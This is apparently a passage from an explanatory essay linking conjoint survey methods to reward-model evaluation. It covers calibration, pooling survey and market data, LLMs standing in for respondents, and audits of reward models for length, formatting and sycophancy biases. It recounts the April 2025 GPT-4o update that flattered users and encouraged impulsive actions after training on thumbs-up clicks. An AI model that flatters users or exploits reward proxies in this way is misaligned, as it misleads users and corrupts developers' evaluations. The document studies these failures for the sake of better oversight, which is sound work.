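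Two reviews have pooled studies of this kind. The earlier one is *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018). The later one is *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues found 14 studies, ten of which had enough data to pool. They also repeated the calculation without three studies from the team of Esther de Bekker-Grob, a co-author of the review.

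| | 2018 review | 2025 review | 2025 review without one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 89% | 85% |
| Specificity | 34% | 52% | 39% |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.81 | not given |

The area under the curve combines sensitivity and specificity. For a single model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen person who said yes gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who said no. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The reviewers fitted their curves through the results of different studies, so their figure is a rougher guide.

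Zhang and colleagues see the higher figures as a sign that predictions have improved. However, most of the improvement in specificity depends on results from de Bekker-Grob's team, which vary. In the team's 2022 study of bowel cancer screening, the model correctly predicted only 3 of 48 refusals. The two reviews also counted one older study differently. For one sleep apnoea treatment, the 2018 review counted 49 patients and gave a specificity of 33%, while the 2025 review counted 138 and gave 63%.

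The models may add little to a simple guess. In the 2018 review, they were right in 636 of 844 cases, but 638 people had said yes, so predicting yes for everyone would have worked just as well. The counts in the 2025 review add up to 2,956 predictions, of which 83% were correct. Guessing the more common outcome in each study would have been right 77% of the time. Without the studies by de Bekker-Grob's team, the models were right 69% of the time, compared with 74% for guessing. This comparison slightly favors guessing, since nobody knows in advance which outcome will be more common. Still, it suggests that most of the surveys were little help in predicting which individuals would accept.

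### Why the predictions are usually too high

In nine of the twelve comparisons that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the model overestimated uptake. One reason is that agreeing to something in a survey takes no effort. Quaife and colleagues also point out that people readily commit to a distant but demanding choice, such as giving up smoking, then change their minds as it gets closer. Surveys also leave out some influences on real choices. In a study of childhood vaccination by de Bekker-Grob and colleagues, the opinions of partners, relatives and doctors mattered far more to mothers than the properties of the vaccine.

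These influences do not always make predictions too high. In Singapore, models based on a survey of women admitted for childbirth predicted fewer epidurals than the women had. Answering a survey question about pain relief calmly differs from deciding during labour.

Part of the overprediction comes from how researchers turn probabilities into predictions. Suppose each of 100 people has a 70% chance of accepting a screening test, and the model estimates this correctly. If the researcher predicts yes for everyone whose chance is above 50%, they predict 100 acceptances when about 70 occur. These predictions have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, although every probability was right. Adding up the probabilities instead would have predicted 70 acceptances.

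Lambooij and colleagues calculated uptake both ways. Predicting yes or no for each parent in the follow-up gave 91%. Averaging the probabilities for the whole survey sample gave 76%, with a wide margin of error. Actual uptake in the follow-up group was 84%.

The size of the error also depends on how many people accept. With the pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 52%, a true uptake of 50% would produce a prediction of about 68%. At a true uptake of 81%, the false yeses and false noes would cancel out, and above that the prediction would be too low. Uptake was high in many of these studies, so the same methods might overpredict much more for a service that few people want, though sensitivity and specificity would probably change too.

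### Right predictions from the wrong weights

None of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed checked the trade-offs between attributes against real behaviour. Two calculated trade-offs, but only from the survey. The vaccination study shows why such a check is difficult. Lambooij and colleagues described the real offer by the same attribute levels for every parent when they predicted behaviour. They did not compare parents whose friends all vaccinated with parents whose friends did not, so the follow-up could not show whether the survey estimate of friends' influence was right. It mainly tested whether the model could separate willing parents from unwilling ones.

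Even when real options differ, their attributes are often correlated. Suppose the restaurants in one city rated 4.5 deliver in 20 minutes and those rated 4.0 deliver in 40 minutes. Two analysts agree that each dollar lowers utility by 0.2. Analyst A gives faster delivery a weight of 1.0 and the higher rating a weight of 0.2, while analyst B reverses these two weights.

| Choice | A's prediction | B's prediction |
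|---|---|---|
| Fast and rated 4.5, over slow and rated 4.0, at the same price | 77% | 77% |
| The same choice, with the fast meal costing $4 more | 60% | 60% |
| Fast and rated 4.0, over slow and rated 4.5, at the same price | 69% | 31% |

The analysts will agree about every order in the city, whatever the prices, even though A thinks faster delivery is worth five dollars and B thinks it is worth one. But if the app hires couriers to speed up deliveries from the lower-rated restaurants, at least one analyst will be badly wrong. The city's sales, like the car dealer's records, fit both estimates equally well, so they can't show whether a survey's answer is true of real customers.

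Orme and Heft give an example in which models that had predicted real sales fairly well made very different predictions about a new product. They asked what would happen if a brand that came in a square bottle also came in a round one. Shoppers hardly cared about the shape, but the simplest model predicted that the brand's share would rise by 68%, because it treated the round bottle as a new product that would take customers from every brand in proportion to that brand's share. The best model predicted a rise of 11%, since most buyers of the round bottle would otherwise have bought the square one.

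Two survey methods can also produce similar weights for most attributes but a different weight for one. Chapman and Alford (2014), in *Comparing results of CBC and ACBC with real product selection*, gave the same respondents two kinds of conjoint survey about a computer accessory, one of which adapted to their answers. The results were generally similar, but estimated price sensitivity was higher in the adaptive survey.

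Among the health studies, a Dutch study of hospital choice comes closest to testing trade-offs. Its model predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but only 21.7% did, and most patients went to hospitals nearby. For cataract surgery, the model predicted a 53.6% share for the leading hospital, and the actual share was 34.4%. Patients may care more about distance than their survey answers implied. They may also have known less about quality when choosing a hospital than when answering the survey, which gave them that information. In that case, the estimated weights could be right for informed patients.

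A better test would randomly vary the attributes of real choices. The delivery app could offer customers facing a 40-minute wait delivery in 20 minutes for a randomly chosen fee. If faster delivery is worth about five dollars to the median customer, about half should accept at that price. The app could also vary which restaurants the offer applies to, to test whether the amount customers will pay for faster delivery depends on the restaurant's rating.

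### Benchmark scores for reward models

Reward models are usually tested on how often they pick the preferred response, which is close to a holdout task. Many benchmarks take prompts and responses from sources other than the training data, which is more like giving people a second questionnaire. The closest equivalent of a market test is to use the reward model to select responses or train a system, and then measure how good the results are.

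*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two uses, picking the best of several responses from an existing system and training a system. Models with higher scores generally picked better responses. Scores were a less reliable guide to training results. A reward model needed a reasonable score to train a system well, but some high-scoring models gave poor results, especially when they were built on a different base model from the system being trained.

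The first result is not surprising, because picking the best of several responses is much like the benchmark task. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, not just their order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a system very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the system tends to write. A less accurate model that spreads its scores more widely can produce a better system in the same time. The spread depends on which responses the system writes, so a reward model that works well for one system may work badly for another.

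A good benchmark score also doesn't show whether a reward model favors accuracy or length if the more accurate responses tend to be longer. RM-Bench addresses this by pairing right and wrong answers of different lengths, but by design it always counts the right answer as better. It therefore tests whether a reward model lets length outweigh correctness, but not how much extra length people would accept for, say, one more useful fact. To measure that, developers need human choices between responses in which both attributes vary independently.

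### Language models in place of respondents

Some researchers hope to avoid the cost of human respondents by asking language models to answer in their place. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested this with five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama models) on six published conjoint studies in political science. The studies contained 13 experimental set-ups and covered topics such as immigration, housing and the choice of candidates. For each human respondent, they gave a model that person's demographic details and the same profiles, then compared the model's choices with the human choices.

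In every set-up, all five models passed the easiest test, which checks whether the profiles a model chooses contain each attribute level about as often as the profiles people choose. But random choices might pass it too. Suppose that half the profiles show a woman candidate and people choose the woman's profile 55% of the time. A model choosing at random would pick her profile 50% of the time. The distance between those two rates is about 0.035 on the measure Hung and colleagues used, and they counted anything below 0.3 as a match.

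No model passed the strictest test, reproducing the choices of individual respondents. The required score of 0.7 was demanding because people's choices are partly random, but conjoint researchers who study differences between people would need a score close to that.

The results for attribute effects were in between. The models usually got the direction of an effect right, such as whether a trait made an immigrant more or less acceptable, but they were much worse at estimating its size. Their typical error often exceeded five percentage points, about the size of a typical effect in such experiments, and usually too few of their estimates fell within the human margins of error to pass. Differences between subgroups of people were even harder to estimate. Results also varied between models, often by more than sampling error could explain, but changing how random a model's answers were made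 little difference.

The models are now old, and Hung and colleagues deliberately avoided ones that reason at length before answering, so newer models may do better. But these studies were published and widely cited before the models were tested, so the models may have learned some of the findings from their training data. That would make them look better than they would on a new survey.

Knowing only whether each attribute raises or lowers preference may be enough for a pilot that looks for obvious flaws in a questionnaire, but not for estimating willingness to pay, which depends on the ratio of two weights. The same problem arises when developers use language models in place of human annotators to compare responses. A reward model fitted to those comparisons might reward both accuracy and brevity, as people would, but give one too much weight relative to the other. A developer could check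 by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs, fitting weights separately to the human and machine choices, and comparing the ratios.

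## Correcting survey estimates with behaviour outside the survey

When a survey's weights predict real choices badly, the analyst can use the real choices to correct them. The simplest correction changes one number, the scale, and keeps the survey's trade-offs. More ambitious methods re-estimate all the weights from the survey and market data together.

### Matching the noise of real choices

Suppose the delivery survey implies that 73% of people will take the faster of two otherwise equal meals, but only 60% of the app's customers do. The utility difference that fits the customers is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405, compared with 0.995 in the survey. The analyst multiplies every weight by 0.405/0.995, or about 0.41. Predicted choices move toward 50–50, but faster delivery is still worth five dollars.

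One choice isn't enough to justify this, because customers might be as consistent as respondents but care less about speed. The analyst should check the factor on other attributes. In the survey, 60% took the meal that cost two dollars less. If extra noise explains the whole difference, about 54% of customers should take the cheaper meal.

Rescaling leaves willingness to pay unchanged, but it can change what a firm should sell and at what price. *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019) shows this with two firms, each selling a smartwatch in silver or gold. The first firm has chosen silver, which about two thirds of respondents prefer. The second firm picks a colour, and then both adjust their prices until neither can gain by changing its own. The table gives the second firm's profit in dollars per potential buyer, ignoring costs.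 The relative part-worths are the same in both columns.

| Second firm's colour | Scale of 0.8 | Scale of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 72.7 | 112.6 |
| Gold | 81.2 | 106.6 |

At the higher scale, small price differences move many buyers, so two firms selling silver watches would force each other's prices down. The second firm does better with gold, which fewer people want but has less direct competition. At the lower scale, buyers react less to price, so the firm can profitably compete for the larger group.

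To find out which scale was realistic, Hauser and colleagues surveyed people about smartwatches. Three weeks later, the same people could choose one of 12 watches in a mock market or buy none. In the first survey, some respondents had seen plain text descriptions, and their choices had no consequences. Others had seen realistic images and had a small chance of receiving a watch based on their answers. The researchers set the scale of the text survey to 1.00 and measured the other scales relative to it.

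| Survey | Scale in the survey | Scale in the later market |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no consequences | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Realistic images, possible prize | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The second firm's best colour changes at a scale of about 0.6. The firm would therefore choose gold based on the uncorrected text survey, but silver based on the corrected one. With the better survey, the corrected scale is so close to 0.6 that the two colours are about equally profitable.

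Answers to the text survey were more consistent but predicted people's later choices less well. They predicted the chosen option correctly 24% of the time, compared with 39% for the better survey and 7.7% for guessing. A high scale, which reflects consistent answers within a survey, is therefore a poor sign of quality, since people can answer simple questions consistently even when the questions are not much like a purchase.

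Rescaling wouldn't have made the two surveys agree, because respondents who saw realistic images also gave the watch band more importance relative to price, and a single multiplier can't change relative importance. The later market was also hypothetical, so its scale may differ from that of choices in real shops.

The scale of a reward matters when developers add rewards from different sources. Suppose an agreeable but wrong answer scores 1.0 lower than a correct one on a reward fitted to annotators' choices and 0.7 higher on a reward fitted to users' feedback, so the correct answer has the higher total. If the developer then filters out careless clicks and the scale of the user reward doubles, the wrong answer's lead on that reward grows to 1.4 and that answer now has the higher total, although nobody's preferences have changed.

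### Answers that change when the question is repeated

Analysts can also measure noise inside the survey by asking the same question twice. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published political science studies with new respondents. Each person made five choices and then saw the first pair again, with left and right swapped. On average, 77% gave the same answer, about halfway between random answering (50%) and perfect consistency. None of the 9,472 people in the whole project reported noticing a repeat.

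The correction assumes that each person has a true preference between the two profiles and reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$r = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2$$

With *r* = 0.77, τ is about 0.13. Such errors shrink the measured effect of every attribute on the share of people who choose a profile. To correct for this, the analyst divides the effect by 1 − 2τ, here 0.73. A measured effect of 10 percentage points becomes 13.6.

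The correction changes all the effects within one group by the same proportion, so their relative sizes stay the same. Comparisons between groups can change much more, because some groups answer less consistently. Suppose an attribute has an effect of 10 points among older people, who repeat their answers 85% of the time, and 9 points among younger people, who repeat theirs 70% of the time. The corrected effects are 12.0 and 14.2, so the younger group cares more. Clayton and colleagues calculated 1,870 such differences between groups across the eight studies. The correction enlarged 82% of them, reduced 12%, and reversed the sign of 5%. In one study, Republicans had appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, and the correction reversed this.

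This correction moves effects away from zero by removing noise from survey answers, which may be useful for studying what voters want. Hauser and colleagues' rescaling instead moved predicted choices toward 50–50, because sales forecasts need to include as much noise as real shoppers' choices will have.

The two approaches also interpret a changed answer differently. In the random utility model, a person who slightly prefers one option may choose the other without making a mistake, because the random part of utility outweighed the preference that time. People should then change their answers less often when one option is clearly better. Clayton and colleagues found no such pattern in realistic studies. In their most direct test, two samples judged the same 48 pairings of news stories, and agreement on a pairing in one sample only weakly predicted agreement in the other (a correlation of 0.23).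 With 50 to 100 people per pairing, true differences in agreement of about three percentage points between pairings would produce a correlation of that size. Differences that small would hardly affect the correction.

Researchers can also apply the method to old surveys with no repeated question. They measure how agreement rises as the two questions in a pair differ on fewer attributes, then extrapolate to zero differences. In all eight studies, the result was close to the rate measured with repeated questions.

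Developers could use the same check on annotators by showing each of them a few comparisons twice. If medical experts seem to reward accuracy more than crowd workers do, the reason may only be that the experts answer more consistently. However, repeating comparisons measures only the reliability of the answers and not their validity. An annotator who always picks the longer response would give the same answer both times, and the correction would not remove that habit.

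### Estimating from survey and market data together

Neither correction helps if customers value one attribute more than the survey implied and another less. To adjust individual weights, analysts fit a single model to both kinds of data. Helveston and colleagues write this pooled model with the attributes valued in money:

$$U^{\text{survey}}_i = \lambda_S\Big(\sum_k w_k x_{ik} - p_i\Big) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad U^{\text{market}}_i = \lambda_M\Big(\sum_k w_k x_{ik} - p_i\Big) + \varepsilon_i$$

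Here *p* is the price and *w* is the dollar value of an attribute, which the model assumes is the same in the survey and the market. The scale λ can differ between them. In the delivery survey, faster delivery has a *w* of 5 and λ is 0.2, which gives the part-worth of 1.0. The analyst looks for the values of *w* and λ that make the choices from both sources most probable. If only one source includes an attribute, its *w* comes from that source alone, so the survey can cover a drone delivery service that no app offers yet.

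In *Reality Check* (2010), Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg applied a pooled model to minivans and found that it predicted held-out purchases better than a model fitted to survey data alone. General Motors had surveyed 199 people interested in buying a minivan, each of whom made 12 choices among vans described by brand, price and styling. The company also had data on 6,870 people who had bought one of the 12 minivans on sale. The researchers fitted the model to about a third of these buyers and tested it on the rest. These figures come from a 2008 draft of the paper and may differ from the published ones.

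The survey respondents and the buyers were different people and might have had different tastes, so the researchers assumed only that people with the same characteristics have the same preferences on average. These characteristics included income, children and 25 groups of reasons for buying, such as safety or cargo space, which buyers had ticked on a questionnaire.

| Basis for prediction | Average probability given to the minivan each buyer chose |
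|---|---|
| Survey only | 7.0% |
| Market shares | 8.4% |
| Survey and purchases, without buyers' characteristics | 8.6% |
| Survey and purchases, with buyers' characteristics | 11.7% |

The survey-only model did worse than giving each of the 12 vans an equal 8.3% chance. Adding purchases corrected this, but most of the further improvement came from the buyers' characteristics. Buyers had reported their reasons after the purchase, and someone who bought a van with a long warranty may have ticked "warranty" because they now had one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information nobody would have before a sale. The researchers didn't test a model fitted to purchases alone, so the comparison can't be used to measure how much the survey contributed.

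Pooling changed the weights on brands a good deal but hardly changed those on price and styling. The researchers think people see brands differently when they are actually shopping. However, each brand sold only one minivan, so the brand's weight in the market data also included anything else buyers liked or disliked about that van, such as its seats. A manager who read the new weight as the value of the brand name could misjudge how a different van from the same brand would sell.

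### When the market data are wrong too

The minivan example reflects a more general problem with market data, which are subject to omitted-variable bias. Helveston and colleagues reviewed 29 studies that pooled survey and market data, and only one had considered this bias. To test its effect on pooled estimates, they simulated choices with a known true value for an attribute. Each dataset had 1,500 survey choices and 1,000 market choices. In half the cases, the market data had a hidden attribute, like car styling, that roughly doubled the apparent value of the other attributes.

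Researchers usually use a likelihood ratio test to decide whether to pool. The test rejects pooling if two separate models fit much better than the pooled model. Helveston and colleagues set it to reject valid pooling 10% of the time. The table gives the result for each case and how often the test rejected pooling.

| Value according to the survey | Market data sound | Market data distorted by the hidden attribute |
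|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | Pooled estimate too low (100% rejected) | Errors partly cancel (100% rejected) |
| The true value | Pooled estimate correct (11% rejected) | Too high, but better than market data alone (100% rejected) |
| Twice the true value | Pooled estimate too high (100% rejected) | About twice the true value (12% rejected) |

In the bottom right case, both sources are wrong by the same amount, so their estimates match and the test doesn't detect the error. This could easily happen, because hypothetical choices and missing data on styling can both make people seem to care less about price than they do. A researcher who found similar values in both sources would probably feel reassured.

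The test also rejected pooling in two cases where pooling brought the estimate closer to the truth than using the market data alone did. Researchers can use the test to detect a disagreement between the sources, but not to determine which source is wrong.

The test becomes even less reliable when all the buyers choose from the same products. In simulations with only one set of products, it rejected pooling 81% of the time even though both sources were sound. The test assumes that the unexplained parts of buyers' choices are independent, but if one car is unusually attractive, it affects the choices of all 1,000 buyers. Adding buyers doesn't solve this. The minivan study had thousands of buyers but only about a dozen monthly sets of vans and prices.

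One could first correct the market data, for example by giving each product its own constant. This removed the bias in the simulations, but with only three sets of products it also left little information in the market data. When the survey overstated the attribute's value by a factor of two, the test then detected the disagreement only 23% of the time, and the pooled estimate mostly followed the survey.

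The amount of data from each source matters for the same reason. In the case where the survey gave half the true value and the market data erred the other way, Helveston and colleagues increased the number of survey choices from 750 to 3,000. The survey's share of the information about the attribute rose from 41% to 81%, and the pooled estimate moved toward the survey's wrong value. They recommend calculating this share because sample sizes alone can mislead.

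### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

For a reward model, the closest equivalent to market data is the behaviour of people who use the finished system. They rate answers, keep using the system or stop, and take part in A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to randomly chosen users. A developer could pool these data with annotators' choices, using the same feature weights for both groups and a separate scale for each.

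OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is a warning about relying on such data. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model, which was then the main one in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update that increased sycophancy added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably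 made the problem worse.

OpenAI blames the clicks only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked good when tested separately. The company called this explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training the model without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

It is easier to explain why the checks before release failed. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter them and then score well on a test that counts their clicks. This resembles the case in Helveston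 and colleagues' simulations where both sources err in the same direction. The good A/B result showed that users liked the model, but it was weak evidence that the new training signal was good.

Sycophancy was also an omitted attribute, because none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests that measure sycophancy directly, and that it will block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results are good.

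### When behaviour is the better guide

A purchase is evidence of what a buyer prefers because the buyer gives up money and could have bought something else. A user gives up nothing by clicking thumbs-up, and the users who click may differ from those who don't. In these respects a thumbs-up is closer to a survey answer than to a sale. Its advantage over an annotator's judgement is that the user asked the question and knows what they wanted. Clicks are therefore probably a good guide to whether an answer addressed the question or had the right amount of detail, but they are a poor guide to accuracy when the user can't check the answer any better than an annotator could.

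Users' behaviour is more informative after they find out whether an answer worked. A programmer who runs a model's code, sees it pass the tests and still uses it a month later has good grounds for approving of it. A patient who thanks a chatbot for reassuring advice hasn't yet learned whether the advice was right.

Continued use is harder to interpret. People may return because the system helps them, because they have got used to it, or because switching is a nuisance. For someone who uses a chatbot for emotional support, more frequent use could be a sign of harm. An A/B test can establish that a new version caused people to return more often, but not which of these reasons applies.

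A developer could learn more by randomly varying one behaviour and recording more than users' first reactions. For example, some users with a business plan might get a model that points out problems, and others one that mostly agrees with them. The developer would compare the two groups' immediate clicks, then ask users some months later how the plan went and which kind of answer they would have wanted. If the agreeable version gets more thumbs-up but users later wish they had heard about the problems, the clicks accurately record what users enjoyed but give the wrong weight for training.

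OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before the other one, points in this direction. It says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and that OpenAI would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with flattery that people tire of and advice that soon goes wrong. But long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, and a user who never finds out that a chatbot's tax advice cost them money may stay satisfied for years.

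## Finding which features a reward model pays for

A developer who has fitted a weighted sum to people's choices can look up the weight on each feature. Most reward models are large networks with no such list. To find out which features such a network rewards, researchers can use it to score many responses and then analyse the scores, much as they would analyse a conjoint respondent's answers. In some ways this is easier than surveying people. Scoring a response takes little compute, and the same response normally gets the same score every time, so scoring adds little random noise. But features still occur together in ordinary text, and the results of an audit depend a good deal on how researchers account for this.

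### Regressing scores on features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used regression to study what a reward model learned from one dataset. The dataset had 160,800 pairs of dialogues from a public Anthropic collection, and people had picked the more helpful or less harmful dialogue in each pair. They scored the dialogues with two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. OpenAssistant had trained both models on the same earlier data, but only the second on Anthropic's pairs as well.

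GPT-4 Turbo then marked whether each dialogue had each of 19 features. The dataset was supposed to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones a model might learn to reward by accident. The researchers regressed the scores on these features, with a separate constant for each prompt.

In the first model, a harmless dialogue scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. In the second, it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The second model still rewarded eloquence, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.40. Training on Anthropic's data therefore shifted weight toward what its designers wanted.

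In 26% of pairs, the second model still preferred the dialogue that people had rejected, compared with 43% for the first. Some of these failures may come from inconsistent human choices. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both models had ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both had ranked wrongly. However, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may share a bias that the annotators didn't have.

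The weights are subject to the errors described earlier. GPT-4 Turbo's labels contain mistakes, so some of the 0.81 weight on eloquence may reflect helpfulness, which is harder to judge. Revel and colleagues also dropped any feature when the others predicted more than 80% of its variation. This is standard practice and keeps the estimates stable, but it shifts the dropped feature's weight onto the remaining features.

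### Controlling for style in human votes

The same kind of regression can separate style from substance in human votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for one. The site ranks the models with Bradley–Terry, giving each a strength β. In 2024 its operators added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_s \gamma_s z_s)}}$$

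Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, bold passages or list items, and γ is its weight. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if they wrote in the same style.

Suppose that model A beats model B in 60% of votes, so its log-odds of winning are 0.405. A also writes longer answers, and voters' preference for length accounts for 0.3 of that figure. Without the length advantage, the log-odds would be 0.105, and A would win about 53% of the time.

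LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, reported that the adjustment put Claude 3.5 Sonnet level with the latest ChatGPT model at the top of the ranking for hard prompts and moved Llama 3.1 405B up to third. According to Arena, as the site is now called, length had by far the largest effect of the style features. Scale AI's similar leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (unrelated to Revel and colleagues' study), also controls for how long each answer takes to load.

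Whether controlling for length is fair depends on why long answers win. If voters like them for their extra facts, subtracting the effect of length also removes credit for those facts. The adjusted ranking is then a poor guide to which model people would rather use, though it may still help someone who wants to know which model writes better 200-word answers.

### Changing one feature at a time

The closest equivalent of a conjoint design is to edit one feature of a response and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. Language models can make these edits at scale, but it is hard to change only one thing in a text.

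*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and left the others unchanged. A reward model should penalise typos, but the first letter should not affect its score. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone comparing the two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

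To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. This third version also scored −5.6. It differs from the second in its first letter, but neither has typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double rewrite gave an effect close to zero however many typos the researchers added. The single rewrite and a simple comparison of average scores both became more misleading as the typos increased. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

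Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. Spelling corrections meet the first condition because GPT-4o makes them in either direction. Rewrites that change length may not meet it, because a model tends to add facts when it expands an answer and drop them when it shortens one, so the changes in content don't cancel out.

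When the researchers applied the double-rewrite method to several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length and complexity than the simple comparison suggested. They conclude that much of what people call length bias may come from comparing long and short responses that also differ in other ways. Developers had designed one of the models to reward length less than an earlier model did. It had improved less by the double-rewrite measure than it seemed to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

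A program can change some features without a language model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put an expression of doubt ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think...") in front of an answer and left the answer unchanged. All five reward models they tested preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with the doubt added. When they added the doubt to correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average.

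An auditor could extend this into a design very close to conjoint analysis by having a program add or leave out the doubtful phrase, bold type and a closing summary at random. All three would then be independent of one another and of the content. This works only for features that a program can add to a finished text, which rules out accuracy. Some combinations will also look odd, such as an expression of doubt before "2 + 2 = 4". Conjoint researchers have the same problem with implausible profiles.

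*DynaCF* (2026) scores each training pair by its sensitivity to single-feature changes. It removes formatting, padding or stock phrases from the preferred response, then measures how much that response's lead over the rejected one changes and whether the lead disappears. If it can't produce a valid rewrite, it sets the pair's sensitivity to zero. An auditor who uses this measure should count those pairs separately, because they were not tested and may still be sensitive.

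A grader can't judge some features from the response alone. Praise is flattery only if the work doesn't deserve it, so a check that counts praising language will also penalise honest praise. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) replaces such a check with a comparison. The grader removes whatever in the prompt reveals the user's opinion, gets a new response from the system, and checks whether the system's judgement changes. If the system praises an essay equally without the user's opinion in the prompt, the praise is probably not sycophantic, though it may still be too generous.

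### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading the text and returning a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for long-winded correct answers to maths questions and subtracted the average for concise correct ones. The difference is a direction that should represent verbosity. They then removed the component along this direction from every response's activations and recomputed the scores. If the scores change, the network was using that direction.

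In an older model built on the DeBERTa network, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method worked less well for sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement with the user couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other damage.

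Many probes only test whether a feature can be read from the activations. For example, *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on reward models' activations to predict ratings of harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It concludes that reward models struggle to capture several of these at once. A classifier could identify verbose responses 79% of the time from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and 80 to 82% of the time from those of reward models built on similar networks. The information was mostly there before any reward training, so finding it in a reward model doesn't show that it affects the score.

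Oddly, several quite different reward models scored almost exactly 90.9% for complexity and 82% for verbosity. This could happen if the classifiers gave nearly every response the most common label.

A probe can only detect a feature that someone has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders, described earlier as a way to suggest attributes from preference data, can also break down a reward model's activations into features without a prepared list. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies them to a model with about seven billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's data. The resulting features included ones for the phrase "I don't know", web addresses and an exchange of thanks. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's reward.

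The reward model scores responses with web addresses lower because links appeared more often in rejected responses in its training data. A reader who searched the data found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained a link, and 199 in which only the preferred one did. These counts don't show that people dislike links, since the rejected links may have been invented or may have pointed to something harmful.

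Switching these features off usually closed only part of the gap in reward between two responses, so other features, or combinations of them, must explain the rest. The approach is probably most useful for suggesting what to test. An auditor can then check each suggestion by editing responses.

### Outputs that have names

Developers name each output of an attribute-based reward model after the ratings they trained it on. Those ratings may measure several things at once, so finding which features the model rewards may still take work, even though each output has a name.

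An informal 2026 analysis of ArmoRM, the model with 19 labelled outputs, scored 1,600 responses from Anthropic's data. The outputs fell into about five groups. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, and safety had correlations of 0.86 with honesty and 0.83 with truthfulness. The analysis also lists outputs for harmlessness and engagement, which aren't in ArmoRM's published list. Some scores may therefore have the wrong labels, though this wouldn't change how much the outputs overlap.

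Such overlap can give a group of attributes more influence on the reward than their share of the weight. Suppose a developer adds up five standardised scores, each with a weight of 1. Safety, honesty and truthfulness have correlations of 0.85 with one another, while clarity and brevity are uncorrelated with each other and with the other three. The first three have 60% of the total weight. But because they tend to rise and fall together, their sum has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.85 = 8.1, compared with 2 for the sum of clarity and brevity, so they account for 80% of the variance in reward.

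The weights also become a less reliable guide to what the reward favors. If the developer sets the weight on honesty to zero, the sum of safety and truthfulness still has a correlation of 0.88 with the honesty score, so the reward still favors much the same responses. The weights are also harder to estimate from human choices. The other two scores predict 78% of the variation in each of the three, so estimating a separate weight for honesty takes about 4.6 times as many comparisons as it would if the scores were unrelated, for the same precision.

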